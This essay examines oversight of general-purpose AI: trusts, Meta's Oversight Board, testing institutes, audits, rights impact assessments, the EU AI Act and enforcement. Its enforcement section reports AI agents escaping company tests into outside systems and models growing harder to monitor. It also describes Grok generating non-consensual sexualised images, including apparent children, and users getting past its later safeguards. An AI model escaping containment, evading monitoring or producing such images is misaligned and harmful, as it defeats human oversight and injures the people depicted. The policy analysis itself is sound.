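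Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

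### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has heard cases since 2020. People who think Facebook or Instagram wrongly removed a post or left one up can appeal to it. Its members compare Meta's decision with the company's own rules and with the test human rights law sets for limits on free expression. Meta must carry out the ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law.

In 2024 the board decided two cases about AI-made nude images that resembled real women, one from India and one from the United States. A user had reported the Indian image, but Meta left it up until the board took the case. The board ruled that both images had to be removed. Those rulings are closer to a remedy for an individual than anything OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Trust offers. But the board couldn't order anyone to change the software that produced the images, and it has no authority over whether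 Meta releases an AI model.

The Oversight Board's wider recommendations are only advice, although Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained in April that Meta had acted hastily and had published nothing beforehand about any human rights due diligence. It asked Meta to assess the effects but could not make it reverse the policy. The board can bind Meta only in individual cases, such as by enforcing a woman's right to have an image taken down, and Meta still writes the rules that apply to everyone else's images.

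Meta pays for the board through a trust and cannot take the money back. This makes the board better protected than Google's council was, but Meta still decides whether to add more when the money runs low.

### Government testers

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests leading AI models, but neither institute can by itself order a company to hold a model back. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, Britain's as the AI Security Institute and America's as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test models under agreements with the developers, sometimes before release. The British institute has said that it is not a regulator and does not certify any system as safe.

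Their findings have nevertheless changed products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. British testers had sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These are good results for bodies with no power to compel anyone. But a one-day repair disrupts a company very little, so these results do not show whether OpenAI would accept a three-month delay if the testers wanted one.

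The testers also look for different problems than most human rights lawyers do. When Britain renamed its institute, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so a job applicant rejected by a CV tool because of her age should not expect its help. The institute does work on preventing AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

### What a real audit would need

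On 3 December 2026, White House officials met the six companies behind the Accord. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

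Those dates allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check, so the first auditors may have to help write them.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against relevant standards, using information that the public can't see. The auditor would examine the whole company as well as its products, because harm can come from a model that staff use only internally, or from a bad decision about a good test result.

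The experts first need access, which may include the model's internal workings, records of how the company trained it, minutes of the meetings where managers approved it, and interviews with staff, depending on the audit. In the hiring example, anyone who can use the model could feed it matched CVs and discover that it prefers younger applicants, but they would need the internal records to discover that employees had found the same bias months earlier and that a manager released the model anyway. To protect companies' legitimate secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

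The auditor must also be free to deliver bad news, which is difficult when the company being audited pays. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between an audit role and a job in the industry. They also want to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A similar waiting period for trustees would have delayed Cuéllar's move from the Trust to Anthropic's management.

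The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines more of the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and an auditor would need level 4 to rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

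The level of an audit matters for how people read the Accord. If a company announces in 2027 that it has passed an external audit, the announcement will mean little unless it states the level. Even a level 2 audit would leave room for a company to mislead its auditor.

An audit can also go out of date quickly. If an auditor finds in January that a model scores older and younger applicants equally, and the provider updates the model in February, the finding no longer describes the model employers are using. Brundage and colleagues therefore want three kinds of checking to run together: periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions; new reviews after a major release or serious incident; and automated monitoring of the model's everyday behaviour. Every finding should come with the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when they stop being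 true.

Companies are some way from letting an oversight body stop a deployment. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Uuk reports that in November 2026 campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties still rest on providers' own declarations. They want officials to be able to verify the computing power and test results that providers report.

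The paper's four risk categories are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Discrimination is not one of them. A biased CV ranking could count as unintended behaviour that harms a third party, but someone would have to ask the auditor to look for it.

None of this gives the auditor a veto, but the auditor may not need one. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits when they buy AI. A public employment service could then refuse any hiring tool whose underlying model lacked a recent audit at the required level, and the provider would lose the sale even though no one had banned the model. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that Congress created after Enron to inspect accounting firms. It could withdraw the accreditation of an auditor that approved everything it audited.

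### The UN bodies and Canada's proposal

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, both limited to non-military uses. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appoints them from the Secretary-General's list, and the United States and Paraguay voted against the February 2026 appointments. The panel summarises research in an annual report. It can tell governments, for example, how strong the evidence is that hiring systems discriminate, but it may not tell them which policy to adopt, and it cannot inspect a company or delay a product's release.

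The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and civil society groups compare their approaches. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, and included human rights among the topics. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules. It may be most useful to smaller countries, which have no institute of their own to test models and few other chances to question the companies that build them.

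Canada has proposed another international body, a Technology Stability Board. Uuk reports that the same European campaigners asked EU leaders to support it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, once chaired. The Financial Stability Board monitors risks to the financial system, brings national regulators together and agrees on standards, but it can't fine a bank or compel a government.

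If Canada intends the same design, the new board could warn governments about a model and press them to respond together, but stopping a deployment would still be up to a national authority. For now the board is only a proposal and has no powers.

### Should overseers have a veto?

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the veto out. Companies will probably show more to advisers who can't block them, and government institutes got access to models this way before any law required it. A veto also gives a few people a great deal of power. If five trustees who choose their own successors keep a medical model off the market by mistake, patients go without it and cannot vote the trustees out. Drastic powers can also be hard to use. OpenAI's directors dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

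Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, offers some evidence that advice alone can stop a deployment. In 2019 its AI ethics board advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. Three years later a majority of the board opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon still announced a plan to develop such drones for schools, nine of the twelve members resigned, and the company paused the project within days. The board had delayed a deployment without having a veto, and no one can show that the bodies overseeing general-purpose models have done as much.

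But the Axon board could resign like that only once. The resignations also worked because Axon had announced the drones, so the members knew about the plan and the public understood why they left. An adviser who learns about a model under a confidentiality agreement may not be free to explain a resignation. Meta's experience is even less encouraging, because its board gave detailed public advice about the January 2025 changes and Meta was still free to keep those changes.

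A power to delay would avoid some of the problems on both sides. An oversight body could hold a release for, say, 30 days if it published its reasons, and the company could then go ahead only after publishing an answer. A mistaken objection would delay a product by a month rather than stop it. The members would also be more likely to use this power than one that could ruin the company. It would help the job applicant only if the body's mandate included discrimination and its members could see the test results. The delay would also have to apply to every developer, because a company that accepted it alone would give its rivals a month's head start.

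## Can human rights duties apply to a model with no fixed purpose?

To judge whether a model discriminates, one has to know what people will use it for. A model that associates youth with energy does little harm when it writes a poem, but an older applicant can miss out on an interview if an employer uses the model to rank CVs. But the provider releases the model before knowing everything customers will use it for.

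One response is to put the duties on deployers. The employer knows what the job is, who applied and how much the recruiter relies on the ranking. It can also create the bias itself by telling an unbiased model to look for "energetic recent graduates", which will make the model mark down older people. A provider that had to assess every possible use would either write an assessment too general to be useful or never release the model.

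Others want to put the duties on providers, because only the provider can retrain the model. A provider can also test once for a bias that thousands of employers would otherwise each have to find, though most lack the skill. Providers also know more about future uses than this dispute suggests. OpenAI's usage policy has a rule about employment decisions, so OpenAI plainly expected customers to use its models for them.

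Both sides are right about some harms. The provider is better placed to find a bias that appears wherever the model is used, while the employer is better placed to find one that arises in its own office. But the law mostly requires a separate assessment of each use, and some harms become visible only across many uses.

### How a rights impact assessment works

A rights impact assessment is a written study of how a system may affect people's rights, made before or during its use. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a method with four elements. Suppose a city's welfare office wants to use a general-purpose model to sort benefit claims into those staff can approve quickly and those they should investigate.

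1. Analyse the context. Officials describe the system's purpose, its data and the people it will affect. They look for risks in the setting, in the system's design and in the way staff will use it. For each possible harm they estimate scale, scope and reversibility, as under the UN Guiding Principles, and also how likely it is.
2. Consult the people affected. Officials give particular attention to those who are most at risk and least able to influence the system. They also consider what their own backgrounds might lead them to miss. Someone who has never claimed benefits may not realise that a two-week delay can mean unpaid rent.
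3. Assess the harms in detail. Officials work out how each harm could come about, and revise their first estimates using what claimants told them.
4. Plan what to do. Avoiding a harm comes first, then reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier position, and finally compensating them. The office might keep disability claims away from the model altogether, have an official check every other flagged claim, and repay anyone whose money it wrongly stopped.

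Officials then repeat the exercise when the model, the law or the claimants change.

The most valuable part is probably a set of "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all. Officials ask whether an existing process would work better, whether the data represent the people affected, and whether the office has enough staff to manage the risks. If they decide the use is incompatible with human rights, they can stop there.

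The Council of Europe lets each team decide how to combine the estimates, and this choice can change the result. If officials score the harm to five rights from 1 to 4, the welfare system might get 4 for the right to social security and 1 for each of the others. The average is 1.6, which looks mild for a system that could leave a family without income. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert guide for EU-funded researchers, takes a stricter approach. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights.

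HUDERIA is not binding, and a state can join the Council of Europe's AI Convention without using it. A team that uses it can still skip the consultation. In April 2026 the Council of Europe had not yet produced the detailed materials on whom to consult and how.

The first element also depends on how a model is used. The Council of Europe gives the examples of a regional agency that filters about 10,000 job applicants a year and a government system that decides who in a whole country can receive benefits. The same general-purpose model could be used in both. Its provider could assess each use, but could not say how many people the model affects, or how badly, without choosing a use first.

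### Who must complete an assessment in the EU

*Article 27* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, makes one kind of assessment compulsory for two groups of deployers. The first is public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, when they use high-risk systems in any of the Act's eight areas except critical infrastructure. The second is anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

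An ordinary private employer is in neither group. The city council would have had to complete this assessment for the CV-sorting tool if the rejected applicant had applied there, but nobody would have had to if she had applied to a supermarket.

A deployer must describe:

- the work in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the people and groups likely to be affected
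- the specific risks of harm to them, given what the system's provider has disclosed
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm happens, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system, and update the answers if it considers that something has changed. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the system's provider. It then sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the system. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval.

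The Commission published a draft of that form on 16 November 2026. The AI Office wrote it with help from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The form's questions follow the list in Article 27, and a draft explanatory notice covers who must complete it and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is also recruiting deployers to try the form on their own systems. The final version will be compulsory and available as an online tool. The duty itself starts on 2 December 2027.

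The trial is a good idea because a form that looks sensible may prove hard to complete when an official has only the information a software firm has chosen to share. It also partly meets the request by ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, for meaningful public consultation on the template. The Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) is worried instead about the Act's filter for high-risk systems, which it wants regulators to apply narrowly. If a provider decides that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, the deployer's duty under Article 27 also disappears.

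An amended version of Article 27 lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessments they already write under EU privacy law. But Article 27 doesn't include HUDERIA's question about whether to use AI at all, and it doesn't require deployers to consult the people affected. As the UN working group complained, it also has no rule about which results should stop a project.

### One model, three uses

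Suppose a provider's most advanced model, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, is used in three ways in Europe. Teenagers study with it at home through the provider's own chatbot. A supermarket ranks job applicants with a software firm's tool built on the model. A city's welfare office sorts claims with another firm's tool, also built on the model. For the table, suppose too that the Act's high-risk rules already apply and that the Council of Europe's Convention is in force.

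| | Study helper | Ranking applicants | Sorting welfare claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: the model's provider | Documents the model, manages systemic risk and tells users they are talking to AI | Documents the model, manages systemic risk and gives the software firm the information it needs | Same as for ranking applicants |
| AI Act: the deployer | None, because private use does not count | The supermarket oversees the tool and informs applicants | The office oversees the tool, informs claimants and completes the Article 27 assessment |
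| Convention | The state must address risks from the provider, in the EU's case through the AI Act | The same, for the provider and the supermarket | Binds the state directly for the office's conduct |
| UN Guiding Principles (not binding on companies) | The provider looks for harm to children and acts on it | The provider and the supermarket each look for discrimination | The provider looks for harm to claimants; the state must protect them |

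In the last two cases the software firm has the heaviest duties under the Act, because it is the provider of a high-risk system.

The Act treats the study helper most lightly. It would be high-risk if a school used it to evaluate what pupils had learned, but not if it only explained algebra to a teenager at home. Yet Mantelero points out that a robot companion for education could affect the rights of the child and freedom of thought, and a chatbot that discusses history or religion with a 14-year-old raises similar questions. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, but a teenager's conversations can move beyond that purpose. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide, began using ChatGPT as a study aid.

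The AI Act doesn't require anyone to assess such effects unless the provider decides they are a systemic risk. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the provider should assess them anyway. The Council of Europe recommends, but does not require, that companies' assessments cover what third parties do with their AI.

For the hiring tool, the software firm has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving deployers better technical information. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that risks from the underlying model would therefore not be covered, since redesigning the tool doesn't change the model.

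That probably goes too far. A firm that finds age bias can remove graduation dates from CVs before the model reads them, choose another model or warn the supermarket. But some biases are harder to avoid. If the model infers age from an old-fashioned phrase, the firm may not know what to remove and may not be able to look inside the model to find out.

The welfare office has the fullest set of duties, but it depends heavily on what others tell it. CDT complained that the March 2025 draft of the Code of Practice required providers to record how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to share this with the businesses building on the model. The 2026 amendments require a written agreement between the software firm and the model's provider, which should help.

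Suppose a woman of 60 applies to twenty employers whose tools all run on this model, and it marks her down each time. She runs out of money and claims welfare, and the same model flags her claim for investigation because of her irregular work history. Each software firm has examined its own tool, and the welfare office has assessed its tool's effect on claimants, but no one has had to assess the model's combined effect on her life. HUDERIA includes a question about harm from several systems working in tandem, but Article 27 does not. Only the model's provider is connected to all twenty-one decisions, and whether it has to look for the pattern depends on the meaning of systemic risk.

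### The dispute over the Code of Practice

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that at least equal the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact, because of either the models' reach or their negative effects on areas such as public health and fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread widely. In 2025 the Code's drafters and their critics each relied on a different part of this definition.

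The third draft, in March, put discrimination and privacy on a list of risks that companies could consider. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) complained in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that earlier drafts had called this second category "additional" and the new one called it "optional". The drafters reasoned that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as EU privacy law, were better suited to these risks.

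The independent experts who led the drafting gave a further reason in a July statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. They considered the link to frontier capabilities the core of the definition, and had written the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They wanted the Commission to say clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. On that reading, ordinary age bias is not a systemic risk, because much weaker models have it too. They also thought the AI Office was badly short of staff, which is a practical reason not to make it oversee every harm that a model can cause.

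Critics answered that an old bias becomes a different problem when one model spreads it through thousands of products. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the Commission's head of digital policy, argued that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its risks "do not need further narrowing on severity or significance". A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), warned that the draft would make a poor basis for later technical standards because it did not include investigating rights as a first step.

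CDT also questioned whether other laws would fill the gap. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. How privacy law applies to a trained model depends on the case. Under the draft, outside assessors only had to examine the risks the provider had identified, so they could miss any the provider had missed.

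CDT's best evidence was research on dialect. Larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones, but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. A bias that grows as models become more capable is hard to call unrelated to their capabilities. The drafters still have the better argument about the word "specific", because the critics' reading gives it almost no meaning. But the finding suggests that even the drafters' narrower reading should include some forms of discrimination.

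Critics got part of what they wanted in the final text. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes fundamental rights among the types of risk that signatories must start from. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories use these types to list possible systemic risks before major decisions such as releasing a new model. A company that signs can therefore no longer treat the whole subject as optional, but it can still list discrimination, decide that the risk is not specific to its model's advanced capabilities, and do nothing more about it.

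A company can't do that with four of the risks, which include cyberattacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that every signatory must always assess these. For these four, the company must define levels of risk in advance and say what safeguards each level would require. If it accepts that discrimination is a systemic risk, it may use another kind of test to decide how much is acceptable.

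The *Code of Practice for GPAI* gives rights a firmer place once something has gone wrong. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights must report it within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider could therefore have to report unlawful age discrimination that it never had to test for. This will help only if someone discovers the discrimination and tells the provider, which the job applicant would struggle to do.

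### Do assessments change decisions?

An assessment can change a product with a clear purpose. In 2019 the consultancy BSR assessed a Google tool for recognising celebrities in videos and photographs before its release. Google restricted the tool to approved customers, limited which celebrities it could recognise and let them opt out. Google commissioned the study and might have adopted some of these limits anyway. BSR could make specific recommendations because it knew who would use the tool and on whom.

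Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using a new automated system to make or support decisions about people. Their answers produce a percentage score that puts the system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. If a department's answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the risk score falls by 15%. A system with a raw score of 55% would then drop from level III to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The assessment does affect what a department must do, but a department can avoid one of the most important duties by describing its safeguards well.

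Outsiders could also read assessments for very few of the Canadian government's automated tools. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed 303 tools in use or under trial, when the public register held only 18 assessments. This doesn't prove that departments broke the rule, because many of the tools probably fell outside it, for example because they were older or did not affect decisions about individuals.

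In the Netherlands, researchers at Utrecht University reported in 2024 on 15 trials of a human rights assessment at government organisations, in which teams discussed an algorithm's purpose, data and effects on rights. The trials are useful evidence of how officials can carry out such an assessment, but they had no comparison group, so they can't show what the same teams would have decided without the assessment.

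Amsterdam is the clearest case of officials abandoning a model. The city built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed what happened. A council representing welfare recipients objected to the project. Early tests found that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, and developers adjusted the training data to correct this. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. It abandoned the model after the trial showed bias against Dutch citizens and women instead, and no improvement over caseworkers in finding applications that deserved investigation.

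Smart Check was much easier to assess than a general-purpose model because it had one purpose and Amsterdam controlled its design. Even so, before the trial officials had corrected the bias they found, and they learned of the new bias only from real applications. Article 27 requires a welfare office to complete its assessment before first use, but not to run a trial like Amsterdam's.

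## Do regulators use their powers?

Amsterdam's officials dropped their welfare model without a regulator telling them to. Regulators matter most when a company or agency would rather keep its system running. The AI Office has the widest legal powers over general-purpose models, and so far it has mainly used them to ask questions.

### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed a serious failure in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from the company's tests and entered outside organisations' systems. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already talking to both companies by 31 July.

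The unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier that year, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, probably much the same group. The office is growing, according to Fortune (2026). It can also call on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose appointment 1848 reported in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

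Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which contradicts the later date some websites give. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The evaluation unit has only slightly more members than the number of companies that received requests.

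Much of this first round concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

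Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". If a company ignores such a request, the Commission must send another before it can fine the company for not answering.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission. By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission had further asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

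On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed the report two days later and quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had therefore not announced formal proceedings against either company.

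### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

A formal case would have to deal with Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

Lawyers who doubt that the Act covers the two incidents point out that both happened during testing, which legislators exempted. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to enter other organisations' computers. Legislators also had a sensible reason for the exemption. If every failed experiment could lead to a fine, developers might run fewer experiments, including those that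 reveal dangerous behaviour.

On the other reading, the exemption covers the experiment but does not release a provider from its duty to manage systemic risk. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The word "development" would add little if events before release could not count.

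Each model's release date may matter more than either argument. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If Europeans could already use that version, OpenAI would struggle to describe the test as pre-release. If a model was unreleased, the doubters have the better case, since Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing.

Even then, the Commission could act on what the provider did afterwards, without deciding that the experiment itself broke the law. A provider that goes on to release the model has to assess its risks, and an assessment that left out an escape during testing would be hard to defend.

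The exemption also applies only to the AI Act, so developers must still follow other EU laws when they test a model. If an agent enters an organisation's systems during a test, the organisation may be able to sue, and a privacy regulator can investigate if the agent reached personal data.

### Mostly security, so far

Virkkunen said in October that the risks were at present mainly in cybersecurity, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The reported questions reflect that focus, covering theft, escapes, outside evaluation, monitoring and copyright. Copyright counts as a fundamental right because the EU's Charter protects intellectual property, but the questions about it mainly help authors and publishers. A security failure can also harm privacy if it exposes personal data. None of the reported questions is about discrimination.

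This is partly because the high-risk rules on hiring do not apply until December 2027, so the AI Office could not have enforced them in 2026 regardless of staffing. But it can already ask how providers monitor the use of their models. It could ask OpenAI, for example, for the figures on automated hiring that outside researchers can't get. The Office may take a while to do so, because it is a small unit already handling two hacking cases.

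### Grok and the sexualised images

The clearest human rights case of the year began before the AI Office had any enforcement powers. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress her or put her in a bikini. Grok often did so and posted the result publicly, where the woman and her followers could see it. Some of the images showed children.

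The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images it estimated Grok had produced on X in 11 days. It classed about 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies some 3 million images. The sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000. The group did not see the users' requests, so it could not tell how many of the adults had consented or how many of the original pictures were already sexualised. Even if the total were much lower, this one product feature would still have done harm on a larger scale than any individual forger could.

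Authorities responded quickly, and with many different laws:

| Authority | Law | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | National rules on online content | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and restored it within weeks after X promised safeguards |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January |
| California's attorney general | State laws, including one on deepfake pornography | Demanded on 16 January that xAI stop |
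| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Began investigating on 26 January whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Searched X's offices on 3 February, as part of a wider investigation |
| British and Irish privacy regulators | Data protection law | Opened investigations on 3 and 17 February |
| Amsterdam district court | Dutch civil law | Ordered X and xAI on 26 March to stop, or pay €100,000 a day |

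X changed Grok before any of the investigations had finished. On 9 January it limited image requests on the network to paying subscribers. The main effect was that people had to pay to make abusive images. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. The blocks, threats of fines and public anger all came within the same fortnight, so it is impossible to tell which of them led the company to act.

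The fix to Grok was also incomplete. Reuters reporters later asked it to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often stating that the person had not consented, and it produced sexualised images in 45 of their first 55 attempts. The Online Safety Act let Ofcom investigate images shared on X, but not those that people made in the separate Grok app and never shared there.

By the end of March neither Ofcom nor the Commission had fined X over the images, and the Dutch court's penalty was payable only if the companies disobeyed. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other failings under the Digital Services Act, such as misleading "verified" badges.

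The scandal changed the AI Act. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 contained no ban on such tools, but legislators added one and adopted the package on 8 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the ban makes it illegal to sell, put into service or use an AI system that generates child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than a year after the first complaints about Grok, which is fast for the EU.

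The ban has to deal with general-purpose tools such as Grok, as well as programs made to undress people in images. When legislators announced their agreement in May, they said the ban would also cover systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images. Regulators will have to decide which measures are reasonable when a determined user keeps rephrasing a request. They may also have to decide whether a bikini picture counts as intimate, because the announcement described images of a person's intimate parts or of sexual activity.

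Because xAI develops both Grok and its underlying model, the AI Office should be the supervisor. If someone uses Grok to alter a woman's photograph, she can complain through the office's complaint tool, an option the rejected job applicant doesn't have for the model behind a CV tool. But the AI Office can't award compensation, so she would still have to go to court for that.

### National authorities are further behind

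Most of the AI Act's rules on specific uses depend on national authorities, and Gao reasonably concludes that enforcement of these rules will be limited by how ready those authorities are. In March 2026, 19 member states had still not notified a contact point. Some of them may have chosen authorities without completing the formalities, but those authorities can't train inspectors until they are officially established.

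The delay affects human rights more than it affects model security. AKOS lists the systems that national authorities still oversee even when one company builds both the system and the model, including AI for the courts, the police, border control and financial institutions. A migrant or a defendant therefore depends on whichever authority their country has managed to set up.

New York City offers an older example of what happens when a rule arrives without much enforcement. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. An employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The central measure in the audit is simple:

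impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool puts forward 10% of men and 8% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can publish it and keep using the tool. The law requires ratios for sex, race and ethnicity but not for age, so the older applicant in the hiring example would learn nothing about her case from the audit.

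In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may or may not have broken the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool assists decisions enough for the law to apply, and outsiders cannot tell an employer that wrongly stayed silent from one that had no such tool. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" for that reason.

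Employers also have little reason to publish an audit unless they expect the city to check. The penalty for a first violation is at most $500, while a published audit with a poor ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

New York City barely enforced its rules on hiring software, according to an audit that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The responsible department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years, which is unsurprising because most candidates don't know that software ranked them. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and three quarters of the calls about hiring tools were sent to the wrong place.

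The EU's high-risk rules avoid some of these weaknesses, because their fines are far larger and a company can't decide privately that its tool falls outside them. But enforcement will also rely on complaints and on authorities with many other duties.

### The order that took effect within days

A state can act quickly when it wants to, as the US government showed in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July. By comparison, the AI Office took 22 days after gaining its powers to send its first questions.

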